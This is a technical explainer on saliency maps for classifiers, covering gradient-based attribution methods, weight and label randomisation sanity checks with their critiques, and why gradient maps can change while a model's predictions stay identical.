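# Why saliency maps can diverge from model predictions, and how random initialisation, hyperparameters and training data shape them

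## What a saliency map is and what goes into it

A saliency map, or attribution, scores how much each feature of an input mattered to one output of a machine-learning model. The features may be the pixels of an image, the words of a text or the columns of a table. Engineers use these maps to find out why a model went wrong, and a bank could use one to tell an applicant why its model turned down a loan. Both uses assume that the map depends on what the model computes. Experiments since 2018 have cast doubt on this assumption, because some maps hardly changed when researchers destroyed what the model had learned, and others changed a great deal when researchers retrained the model to the same accuracy.

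A saliency map for an image classifier is drawn for a particular input and a particular class, which need not be the class the network ranked highest. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows two maps of one photograph of a dog and a cat, both made from the same network. For the class "tiger cat", the high scores cover the cat, and for "boxer", a breed of dog, they cover the dog instead.

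### How the maps are computed

For an input x, a classifier computes a raw score for each class c, the logit S_c(x). A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest logit is the predicted class. The gradient map is the derivative of one logit with respect to every input feature:

```
M_c(x) = ∂S_c(x) / ∂x
```

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivated the saliency map with a linear model, where the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters to the score. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives. One backward pass through the network computes all of them. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one per channel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest in absolute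 value. They also gave a reason to use logits when describing a companion technique, which generates an image typical of a class. The probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

Gradient maps tend to look noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, traced the derivatives for a single pixel while they moved an image along a path so short that a person could not tell its two ends apart, and the derivatives swung sharply all the same. Their remedy averages the gradient maps of n noisy copies of the input:

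```
SmoothGrad_c(x) = (1/n) · Σ_j M_c(x + ε_j),   ε_j drawn from N(0, σ²)
```

The user chooses the noise level σ and the number of copies n. Judging by eye, Smilkov and colleagues recommended noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, though they added that the best level depends on the image. They saw little change beyond 50 copies. The formula also varies between authors. In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write SmoothGrad with absolute values inside the average. They point out that averaging the signed gradients gives, in expectation, the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model, while averaging their absolute values does not give the gradient of any smoothed model.

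A second trouble with gradients is saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. This function climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only thing that could have raised the output. Integrated Gradients gets round this by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′, which stands for the absence of features (a black image, for example), to the actual input:

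```
IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂S_c(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα
```

In the example, with baseline 0, the single feature now receives a score of 1. In general, the scores sum to S_c(x) − S_c(x′), a property called completeness.

Grad-CAM works inside the network and not at the pixels. A convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps A^k, small grids that record where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the logit over the Z positions of each grid, uses that average as the weight of the grid, and keeps only the positive part of the weighted sum:

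```
α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_ij ∂S_c / ∂A^k_ij
GradCAM_c = ReLU( Σ_k α_k · A^k )
```

Maps computed from the last convolutional layers of the older networks VGG and AlexNet are grids of 14 by 14 cells, so they look like soft blobs once software stretches them over the picture.

Three other methods appear in the studies, and Sarpong and Commey describe them in the same notation. SHAP divides the difference between the output and a reference output among the features. Each feature's share is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the features. LIME fits a simple model, typically a sparse linear one, to the outputs for perturbed copies of the input and uses that model's coefficients as the scores. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output score backward through the layers, keeping the total constant.

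### From training data to map

Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, a causal study of training settings, break the production of a map into three procedures: training, predicting and explaining. They hold the random seed fixed and do not vary the settings of the explanation method. Both matter for the cases that follow, so the chain needs to include them:

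```
weights    = train(data, hyperparameters, seed)
prediction = predict(weights, input)
map        = explain(weights, input, class, explainer settings)
```

A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before a procedure runs, such as the learning rate in training. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. SmoothGrad uses random noise to compute a saliency map, so that step can have a seed too.

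The prediction does not appear in the third line. If the user asks about the predicted class, the prediction determines only which logit the method differentiates. Apart from that, the map and the prediction are separate calculations from the same weights and input. They often change together, because a change in the weights can alter both, but not necessarily by similar amounts.

The explainer settings affect the map but not the model's prediction. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function f = x1·x2 at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns one half to each feature. With the baseline (1, 0), it assigns 0 to x1 and 1 to x2, since only x2 differs from its baseline value. The model, input and output are the same in both cases, and each attribution is correct relative to its baseline.

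### Three things called "the prediction"

Whether a saliency map agrees with "the prediction" depends on what "prediction" means. In the narrowest sense, it means the predicted class. Two networks can both predict "cat" for different reasons, and their maps may show this. Selvaraju and colleagues report that untrained people could use maps to tell a stronger network from a weaker one even when the two made identical predictions. "Prediction" can also mean the class probabilities, which distinguish a network that gives "cat" 51 per cent from one that gives it 99 per cent.

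In its widest sense, the prediction is the whole learned function, which gives the logits for every possible input, including inputs that never occur in practice. The gradient at x depends on how this function changes around x, not on its value at x. Two functions can have the same value at x but different slopes, so two models can give an image the same probabilities and still have different gradient maps.

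Sundararajan and colleagues require an attribution method to give identical attributions for any two networks whose outputs are equal for all inputs, however different the networks are inside. They call this implementation invariance. Gradients and Integrated Gradients meet the requirement. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that LRP does not, while Sarpong and Commey accept that it does under its standard rules in certain architectures. Grad-CAM depends on the feature maps of a hidden layer, so two networks that compute the same function can have different Grad-CAM maps.

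### Two models that agree on all the data

Suppose two features x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, perhaps because the same measurement appears in two columns. Model A computes 2·x1 and model B computes x1 + x2. When both features have the value t, both models output 2t, so their predictions match on every test set from this source. However, model A's gradient is (2, 0) and model B's is (1, 1).

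Both maps are faithful in the sense that each reflects what its model computes. Model A ignores x2, and its map gives x2 a score of zero. For the input (1, 0), which never occurs in the data, A outputs 2 and B outputs 1, so the models do differ. Other methods give the same maps here because both models are linear. SmoothGrad returns (2, 0) for A and (1, 1) for B, and so does Integrated Gradients at the input (1, 1) with a baseline of zero. Two maps can therefore differ without any error in the method that produced them.

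In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) identify three assumptions behind the faithfulness tests in the literature. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. It follows that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg state this assumption without defending it. If "the same predictions" means the same outputs on the available data, models A and B are a counterexample to the assumption. If it means the same outputs on every possible input, the rule for methods is close to implementation invariance, and models A and B don't contradict it.

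Every linear model w1·x1 + w2·x2 with w1 + w2 = 2 fits the data equally well, so the one gradient descent finds depends on the random initial weights. Each step changes both weights by the same amount, because the output on this data depends only on their sum. The sum converges to 2, while the difference w1 − w2 keeps its initial value. A run that starts at (0.5, −0.5) ends at (1.5, 0.5), and a run that starts at (−0.5, 0.5) ends at (0.5, 1.5). These two models rank the features in opposite orders but make the same predictions on the data. A hyperparameter can override the effect of the seed. For example, with a small penalty on the squares of the weights, both runs end close to (1, 1). Changing the data can also override it, since adding a single example with x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and target 2 leaves (2, 0) as the only perfect fit. Deep networks are much less transparent, but different models can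 likewise fit the data equally well wherever the data leave some directions of the input untested.

### Two failures and two purposes

The studies test for two kinds of failure. The first is insensitivity, where a map stays the same although the model has changed substantially. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for it by randomising a network's weights or its training labels and comparing the maps. In the two-feature setting, a method that returned (1, 1) for every linear model would be insensitive. Its map would be right for model B only by luck and wrong for model A, and the method couldn't be used to tell the two models apart.

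An unfaithful map could still look convincing, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg insist on separating faithfulness from plausibility, meaning how much an explanation persuades people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a text model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would accurately describe the model.

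Retraining variability is the difference between the saliency maps of models that were trained for the same task and perform about equally well. Models A and B are a clear example. Retraining variability is less clearly a failure than insensitivity, because the models may really differ, so researchers who find unstable maps have to check whether the instability comes from the models or the method. Low variability alone does not make a method good, since the method that always returns (1, 1) has no variability.

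How much the variability matters depends on the purpose of the map. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) distinguish explaining one trained model from learning about the phenomenon behind the data. They compare two versions of SHAP, which differ in how they treat features whose values count as unknown. The interventional version breaks the link between known and unknown features, while the observational version keeps it and uses what the known values imply about the rest. In a model of five-year mortality that did not use body mass index, the interventional version gave that index no credit, but the observational version gave it some because it correlates with features the model did use. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses the same pair of terms when comparing the two versions on US census data.

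Someone who is refused a loan needs an explanation of the model the bank used. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by their SHAP values and reset them one after another to the average. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking used interventional SHAP values. For a linear model this nearly follows from the definition, because a feature's interventional value is exactly the change in the score when that feature returns to its mean. The experiment therefore illustrates the argument more than it tests it. The argument also holds for models A and B. If the bank uses model A, changing x2 does not affect the applicant's score, so the applicant needs the map (2, 0), even if another seed would have given the bank a different model.

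A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response wants to learn about the genes, not about one particular model. To study this case, Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that tends to pick a few features from a correlated group and drop the others. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. An alternative was to train an Elastic Net, whose penalty makes the model itself spread weight over correlated features.

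The observational version also gives models A and B the same attributions. Each feature can be inferred from the other, so if both have the value t and the mean μ, each receives an attribution of t − μ under both models. This describes model A poorly, because model A never uses x2. But a biologist who trained model A and saw only its gradient, (2, 0), might drop the second gene from the follow-up experiments, even though the data give no reason to prefer the first.

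## Maps compared before and after a network's weights or labels are randomised

If a saliency map would look the same for a network that had learned nothing, it cannot help the loan applicant or the biologist. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this insensitivity by randomising a network's weights in one experiment and its training labels in another. In both, they measured how similar the resulting map was to a normal network's map for the same image.

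### The two tests

The weight test replaces a network's trained weights with random ones. In the cascading version, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the output layer, then the layer below it as well, and so on down to the input, computing a new map at every step. In the layer-by-layer version, they randomised a single layer and kept the trained weights everywhere else, to find out how much the map depends on that layer.

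The tests on photographs used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes of images. Randomising it from top to bottom took 17 steps. Other tests used two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, which reached 99.2 and 98.7 per cent test accuracy on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The same two architectures were also trained on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. The new weights came from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

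For the label test, all the training labels of the two small datasets were shuffled, and each network was trained until it got more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels right. Such a network has memorised its training set and does no better than guessing on new images. If a map barely differs between this network and one trained on the true labels, the map cannot be explaining what the second network learned from those labels. A large difference is harder to interpret, because the two networks come from separate training runs and a second run on the true labels might have changed the map too.

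Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity in four ways. They computed the Spearman rank correlation of the pixel scores, once with their signs and once with absolute values. For ImageNet they added the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the means, variances and covariance of two images in small windows, and the correlation between histograms of gradients (HOGs), which summarise the direction of edges. As a baseline for no similarity, they compared random noise with the gradient maps of 50 images, and the average for each of the four measures was within 0.002 of zero.

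### Results by method

The gradient map changed substantially when either the weights or the labels were randomised. Grad-CAM's map also changed with randomised weights, and it broke into less connected patches with shuffled labels, so Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. Grad-CAM's result depends on the measure, however, because its SSIM scores were among the highest, like those of the methods that failed. It also did poorly in the later study by Karimi and colleagues.

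Guided Backpropagation failed. This method computes a gradient but changes one rule on the way back through the network. Let z be the input of a ReLU and R_out the derivative that arrives from the layer above:

```
gradient:                R_in = 1[z > 0] · R_out
Guided Backpropagation:  R_in = 1[z > 0] · 1[R_out > 0] · R_out
```

The extra factor in Guided Backpropagation sets negative derivatives to zero at every ReLU, which makes its maps much cleaner than gradient maps. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by the Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel. Adebayo and colleagues saw no change in either method's maps on any network or dataset, however many layers they randomised. For a skeletal X-ray, Guided Backpropagation produced almost the same map whether the network had learned to estimate a child's bone age or had completely random weights.

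Part of this result came from a programming error. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, got different Guided Backpropagation maps and confirmed a bug in the original code, which had kept the maps of both guided methods identical for the early layers. The claim that the maps stay the same even when every weight is random is therefore wrong, but the failure for the later layers remains. In the corrected experiment, the Guided Backpropagation map still stayed identical when Sixt and colleagues randomised the last layer of VGG-16, which produces the logits.

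Adebayo and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients and a simpler method that multiplies the gradient by the input. After randomising several blocks of Inception v3, they could still make out the bird in both methods' maps for a photograph of a junco. The maps also stayed similar to the originals by rank correlation of absolute values, SSIM and the HOG measure. The signed rank correlation, however, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. In the label test, many signs changed but the shape of the digit was still visible. An analyst who looked only at the picture could mistake a map from the network trained on shuffled labels for a genuine explanation.

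### How an untrained network can produce a convincing map

An edge detector, a classical routine that marks sharp changes in brightness, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps, and it uses no trained model at all. Adebayo and colleagues explain the likeness with a very small network. It slides one filter w of 3 by 3 weights over a grey image x, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results:

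```
l(x) = Σ_ij ReLU( (w∗x)_ij ),   where (w∗x)_ij = Σ_kl w_kl · x_(i−k, j−l)
```

Here k and l run from −1 to 1. Each pixel away from the border enters nine of the terms in l(x). It affects the output through those terms whose ReLU is active, so its derivative is

```
∂l/∂x_ij = Σ_kl a_(i+k, j+l) · w_kl,   where a_ij = 1 if (w∗x)_ij > 0, otherwise 0
```

This derivative depends on the image only through nine on-off values around the pixel. In a region of uniform brightness, all nine are equal, so the map is flat there. Near an edge, some of them can differ, which changes the derivative.

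A one-dimensional example shows how an untrained filter can produce a map that marks an edge. Suppose a row of pixels has the value 5 up to some point and 1 after it, and a filter computes "next pixel plus this pixel minus 1.5 times the previous pixel". The filter's output is 2.5 among the fives and 0.5 among the ones, so the ReLUs there are active. At the last 5 and the first 1, the output is −1.5 and −5.5, so those two ReLUs are off. The derivative of the summed ReLU outputs with respect to each pixel is 0.5 everywhere except at the four pixels around the step, where it is 2, 1, −1.5 and −0.5. The same filter misses a step up from 1 to 5, which leaves every ReLU active, so a single filter finds only some edges. Adebayo and colleagues only conjecture that something similar happens in networks with many layers.

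Multiplying the gradient by the input can also make a saliency map resemble the image. A black pixel has the value 0, so its score is 0 whatever the gradient, while bright pixels tend to get scores of large magnitude. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by two unrelated random vectors, and Gupta and Arora (2019) point out in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* that the two products look much alike.

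This also explains the gap between the signed and the absolute correlations. Suppose white strokes cover a fifth of a black picture, and we multiply the picture, pixel by pixel, by each of two independent vectors of standard normal numbers. The signs of the two products are unrelated, so the expected correlation between the products is zero. Their absolute values are both zero on the background and mostly well above zero on the strokes, so the Pearson correlation between the absolute values is about 0.58.

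For a linear model f(x) = w·x, Integrated Gradients is exactly such a product. The gradient equals w at every point on the path from the baseline x′ to x, and therefore

```
IG(x) = (x − x′) ⊙ ∫₀¹ w dα = (x − x′) ⊙ w
```

where ⊙ multiplies feature by feature. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* prints w/2 in place of w, because of an extra α inside the integral. With that factor the scores would add up to only half of f(x) − f(x′), which contradicts completeness. The slip has no bearing on the experiments, since halving every score changes neither the ranks nor the normalised map.

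### The theory of Guided Backpropagation and its relatives

The one-filter network adds its ReLU outputs with equal weights. A real classifier gives some of them positive and others negative weights, and under those conditions the gradient and Guided Backpropagation behave very differently. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked this out for a network with one convolutional layer of N filters w_i and random weights throughout. Let y be a small patch of the image and V_i the weight that connects filter i at that patch to the chosen logit. Up to a constant, the patch then receives the following scores:

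```
gradient:                Σ_i V_i · 1[w_i·y > 0] · w_i
Guided Backpropagation:  Σ_i ReLU(V_i) · 1[w_i·y > 0] · w_i
```

Only filters with w_i·y > 0 contribute. They point in all directions on y's side of the origin, so their components perpendicular to y cancel on average, leaving a vector along y. In the gradient, each filter is also multiplied by V_i, which is negative as often as positive, so the average is zero and the map is noise. Guided Backpropagation instead multiplies each filter by ReLU(V_i), which is never negative and has a positive mean, so each patch receives roughly a scaled copy of itself. Together, these copies form the image. The average does not depend on the chosen class, because the mean of ReLU(V_i) is the same for every class.

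The argument holds only when a network has many filters relative to the size of a patch, so it applies to convolutional networks, whose patches are small. In an experiment with random weights, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units still produced a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

Trained weights are not independent random numbers, so for real classifiers Nie and colleagues rely on a looser argument and experiments with VGG-16. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they picked two random classes and measured the distance between the maps for those classes. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for Guided Backpropagation. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a fur hat. This changed the gradient map a great deal but hardly affected the Guided Backpropagation map.

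A different mechanism affects some versions of LRP and several related methods. Sixt and colleagues studied a rule that passes only positive relevance down through the network, so each layer multiplies the vector of scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. The choice of class enters at the top of this product, so it can change only the overall scale of the pixel scores, and normalising the map removes that scale.

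This happens even with two classes and a 2 by 2 matrix. In this example, each layer sends 60 per cent of the first unit's relevance to the first unit below and 40 per cent to the second, and splits the second unit's relevance 30 to 70. After one layer, the explanation for class 1 has the scores (0.6, 0.4) and the explanation for class 2 has (0.3, 0.7). Each further layer multiplies the difference between them by 0.3, so after four layers the scores are (0.433, 0.567) and (0.425, 0.575).

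Sixt and colleagues compared maps for the true class and for a random class on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. The two maps had an SSIM very close to 1 for the methods that converge, against 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a reference input, was the only method with modified backpropagation rules to pass. Its rule mixes positive and negative relevance, and when Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, it converged like the others. This is good evidence for their explanation, because they changed only the factor that the theory identifies. They add that few people had noticed the problem because standard image datasets show only one class of object per picture, so a map that does not depend on the class can still highlight the right object.

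### Can the task decide the result?

The choice of dataset can also make these tests misleading. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network that represents the image at all may produce a map of that digit, which is also a reasonable explanation of the trained network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) conclude in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that similar maps on such a task are not evidence against the method. In their causal diagram, the task confounds the effect of the model on the map because it influences both the trained model and the images used to compute the maps. They propose comparing the trained and random networks task by task, including on tasks that nobody would meet in practice.

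They designed tasks in which the right map differs from a map of the whole picture. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they drew a rectangle or a circle next to some of the digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. They also put pairs of small ImageNet photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, with a label that depended only on the espresso. On every task, the Guided Backpropagation map of the trained network differed visibly from that of a random one. In the espresso and baboon example, the trained network's map covered only the espresso, while the random network's map covered both.

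Yona and Greenfeld support these findings with example maps rather than similarity scores, but the examples do refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. They do not contradict the theory of Nie and colleagues. When Nie and colleagues gave VGG-16 trained weights up to some layer and random weights above it, Guided Backpropagation filtered out more of the image as more convolutional layers had trained weights. Using trained rather than random weights in the dense layers on top made almost no difference. A network that has learned to disregard baboons may well filter them out in its convolutional layers, so they would not appear in the map. But the map would still be nearly the same for every class, so a user could not learn from it why the network chose "espresso" over "banana".

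Yona and Greenfeld admit that their version of the test is weak. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both pass it, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

### The input multiplier

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran the cascading test on Integrated Gradients in an Inception network, with and without multiplying the averaged gradients by x − x′, the difference between the input and the baseline. Without this factor, the maps looked random from the third layer onwards, and SSIM was about half as high as with it. The signed rank correlation was near zero for both variants once the last layer was random. The image structure still visible in the maps after randomisation therefore comes from the x − x′ factor, not from the averaged gradients.

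The multiplier isn't a mistake. If the baseline is black, a black pixel cannot have contributed to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's, whatever the weights are, so its correct attribution is zero in both the trained network and the random one. Most of an MNIST image is black, so two correct maps must agree over most of their area. But the multiplier does make the maps harder to judge, because readers notice the shape and pay little attention to the signs.

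Kokhlikyan and colleagues also tested BERT, a language model, after fine-tuning it to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. After randomisation, the maps with and without the multiplier both became dissimilar to the originals, with a median cosine similarity near zero. They conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to the weights for text than for images. They attribute this to adding up the scores across the long vector that represents each word in BERT's input, which lets positive and negative scores cancel. The choice of measure probably also matters, because cosine similarity takes account of signs, and on images the signed correlation had also dropped to zero.

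Gupta and Arora changed the saliency method rather than the randomisation test. They compute the product of gradient and input for every class, then keep a pixel's positive score only if it is the highest of any class, and a negative score only if it is the lowest. In a random network with 1,000 classes, this keeps only one or two pixels in a thousand, so the map is almost blank and the method passes the test. The remaining scores are unchanged, so the method passes without better estimating any pixel's contribution, though in a trained network comparing classes may remove pixels that support several classes equally.

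### Noise, and structure that survives

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised a more technical objection, to the similarity scores, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Using three ImageNet classifiers and 1,000 images, they found that two kinds of evaluation ranked the methods in opposite orders. In the cascading test, Guided Backpropagation did worse than the gradient, the gradient times the input and Integrated Gradients. They then replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image, one by one, with a blurred copy and measured how far the network's output fell. By this measure, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the three gradient-based methods.

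One reason lies in the formula for SSIM. For a window in maps A and B, it contains the factor

```
(2·σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)
```

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. If the maps are pure noise, the covariance is zero on average and the factor is close to zero. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps with given means and no negative covariance, uncorrelated noise gives the lowest expected SSIM in absolute value. A method that returned random numbers would thus get an excellent score. Gradients of ReLU networks have statistics that resemble noise, so a low SSIM for gradient maps may come partly from the noise and only partly from the new weights.

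Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when a network is randomised from the top, because the lower layers stay intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to some part of the image, no layer above them can, and a faithful map gives that part a score of zero both before and after. Within the last intact layer, the channels (feature maps) with large activations also tend to keep their influence on the output. If one group of units has activations at least ten times as large as those of another group of the same size, and the layer above gets random normal weights, the probability that the small group's summed contribution exceeds the large group's is at most about 3 per cent when the large group's is positive. In a ResNet, skip connections also carry activations past a layer unchanged. After Binder and colleagues randomised one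 of the last convolutional layers of ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits still correlated strongly with the original ones, so the explanation should not have changed much either.

These arguments explain a moderate similarity in a partly randomised network. They are weaker as an explanation for a map that stays *identical* when the output layer is random, as the Guided Backpropagation map did in the experiment by Sixt and colleagues, because the new output layer computes different logits. Binder and colleagues concede that the blurring test gives the network implausible images and that its results depend on how one alters them. A map that marks the textured parts of a single object might also do well in this test without depending on the class, since blurring removes texture. Binder and colleagues still recommend the weight test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomisation affects the map, but advise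 against ranking methods by their scores.

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods for explanations, describes how Hedström and colleagues (2024) average the scores over noisy copies of the input to stabilise them. Averaging should remove some of the advantage that noisy methods have, but it cannot remove the similarity that comes from intact lower layers. Removing that would require randomising the layers from the bottom up or all at once, and the review lists both as established variants.

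### What a pass is worth

The weight test is now a routine part of evaluation. *Unifying VXAI* classes it as a measure of fidelity, or faithfulness. A July 2026 paper by Sarpong and Commey includes a table of choices that papers often leave unstated, meant to help decide what a paper must report before its maps can be interpreted. The table lists "sanity-check failure", a reference to this test, as the characteristic fault of methods that modify backpropagation rules, and gives Guided Backpropagation as the example.

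Methods that fail the test can still be useful. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) notes that modified backpropagation has helped detect spurious correlations, where a network relies on an incidental feature of its training images. It proposes that these maps show which information in the input the network uses, rather than scoring each pixel. For example, such a map could show that a network uses a watermark without showing which class the watermark supports.

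*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, calls sensitivity to the weights a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct explanation. But even a correct map has to change only where the model's use of the input has changed, as the skip connections and the black pixels illustrate. An incorrect map can also pass the test, because passing requires only that the map depend on the weights somehow. For the linear models w1·x1 + w2·x2, a faulty program that returned the weights in the wrong order, (w2, w1), would pass every version of the weight test. For model A, which computes 2·x1, it would return (0, 2) and credit the entire output to x2, which the model does not use.

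## A gradient map that can change while every prediction stays the same

Adebayo and colleagues looked for maps that stay the same when the network changes. Conversely, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) showed in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that a classifier's gradient map can change completely while its class probabilities stay the same for every input.

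### The same function added to every logit

The argument starts from the formula for softmax:

```
p_c(x) = exp(S_c(x)) / Σ_k exp(S_k(x))
```

Suppose we add the same function g(x) to every logit. The factor exp(g) then appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The gradient of each logit, however, gains the gradient of g:

```
exp(S_c + g) / Σ_k exp(S_k + g) = p_c
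∇(S_c + g) = ∇S_c + ∇g
```

Since g is arbitrary, so is the new map. For example, a two-class classifier might have logits 3·x1 and x1. Adding g = −3·x1 + 100·x2 to both gives 100·x2 and −2·x1 + 100·x2. The first logit exceeds the second by 2·x1 both before and after the change, so the probability of class 1 remains 1/(1 + exp(−2·x1)), or 0.88 at x1 = 1. But the gradient map for class 1 changes from (3, 0) to (0, 100). The second map attributes the prediction entirely to x2, although x1 alone determines the probabilities.

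SmoothGrad returns the same two maps, and so does Integrated Gradients at the input (1, 1) with a baseline of zero. The two models with equal features disagreed on inputs outside the data, but these two classifiers give the same probabilities everywhere. Gradients are implementation invariant only with respect to the function being differentiated. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, point out that Integrated Gradients is no longer implementation invariant when applied to logits.

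The last layer of an ordinary network can produce such a shift. It computes S_c = w_c·h(x) + b_c from the hidden features h(x), so adding one vector v to every w_c adds v·h(x) to every logit, which also changes Grad-CAM maps. The derivative of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to logit c is p_c − t_c, where t_c is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. These derivatives sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent leaves the average of the vectors w_c at its random initial value, unless a penalty on the weights shrinks it. With 1,000 classes this average is short, because independent random vectors mostly cancel, but with two classes it is about 70 per cent as long as a single initial vector. Lerma and Lucas infer that two training runs could end with the same probabilities near an input but very different logit gradients, though they don't measure how often this happens.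 Other researchers have deliberately trained networks to produce misleading maps without losing performance.

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) describes a similar case in which the plain gradient is the stable method. Two networks make the same predictions, but one takes MNIST pixels coded from 0 to 1 and the other takes them coded from −1 to 0. Their gradient maps are identical. Their maps differ under gradient times input, and also under Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, because zero is black in one coding and white in the other. The Integrated Gradients maps agree when the baseline is a black image in both codings.

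### Why gradient maps look structured anyway

If a gradient map can be anything, it is surprising that it so often picks out the object in the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret propose an explanation that treats the logits as a description of how likely each image is:

```
p(x, c) = exp(S_c(x)) / Z
```

Here Z is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Applying Bayes' rule to this formula gives back the softmax probabilities. If all classes are equally common, the logarithm of p(x | c) equals S_c(x) plus a constant, and therefore

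```
∇ log p(x | c) = ∇S_c(x)
```

On this reading, the gradient map for "cat" shows which pixel changes would make the image more typical of cats, according to a density model implicit in the network. Adding g makes some images more likely and others less likely, by the same factor for every class. Training a classifier does not directly constrain this factor, because the loss depends only on the probability of each class given the image.

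Srinivas and Fleuret's hypothesis is that gradient maps look sensible when the implicit density resembles the real distribution of images. To test it, they changed the density model of an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. One network had an extra training objective called score matching, which brings ∇S_c closer to the gradient of the true log density. Nobody knows the true density, but integration by parts gives an equivalent objective that does not contain it:

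```
J = E[ trace(∇²S_c(x)) + ½·‖∇S_c(x)‖² ] + constant
```

Minimising J favours logits that peak near each real image, where the gradient is small and the curvature is negative. Computing the trace takes a lot of computation, so Srinivas and Fleuret estimated it from the average change in the logit after adding a little noise to the image. They trained another network to make the trace larger, up to a limit, which should make the density model worse. They trained one more network with only a penalty on the size of the gradient.

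They evaluated the density models by starting from random inputs and following the gradient to raise the logit of a chosen class. A separately trained classifier then labelled the resulting images, and the GAN-test score is the share it assigned to the chosen class.

| Training of the ResNet | Test accuracy (%) | GAN-test score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01 | 59.47 |
| Score matching | 72.20 | 72.75 |
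| Gradient penalty | 76.60 | 80.07 |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87 | 16.40 |

The better a network's density model was, the clearer its gradient maps looked. They were clearest for the networks with score matching or the gradient penalty and noisiest for the one with anti-score-matching. Srinivas and Fleuret also replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients by the image's mean pixel value, and the networks with score matching or the gradient penalty kept more of their accuracy than the others. Those two networks may simply tolerate altered pixels better, so in a second test they used all four sets of maps to choose which pixels to replace for the standard network. The maps from the networks with score matching or the gradient penalty identified the standard network's unimportant pixels better than its own maps did. A map computed from another network's weights cannot reflect the details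 of the standard network, so it may instead reflect what the pictures of a class have in common.

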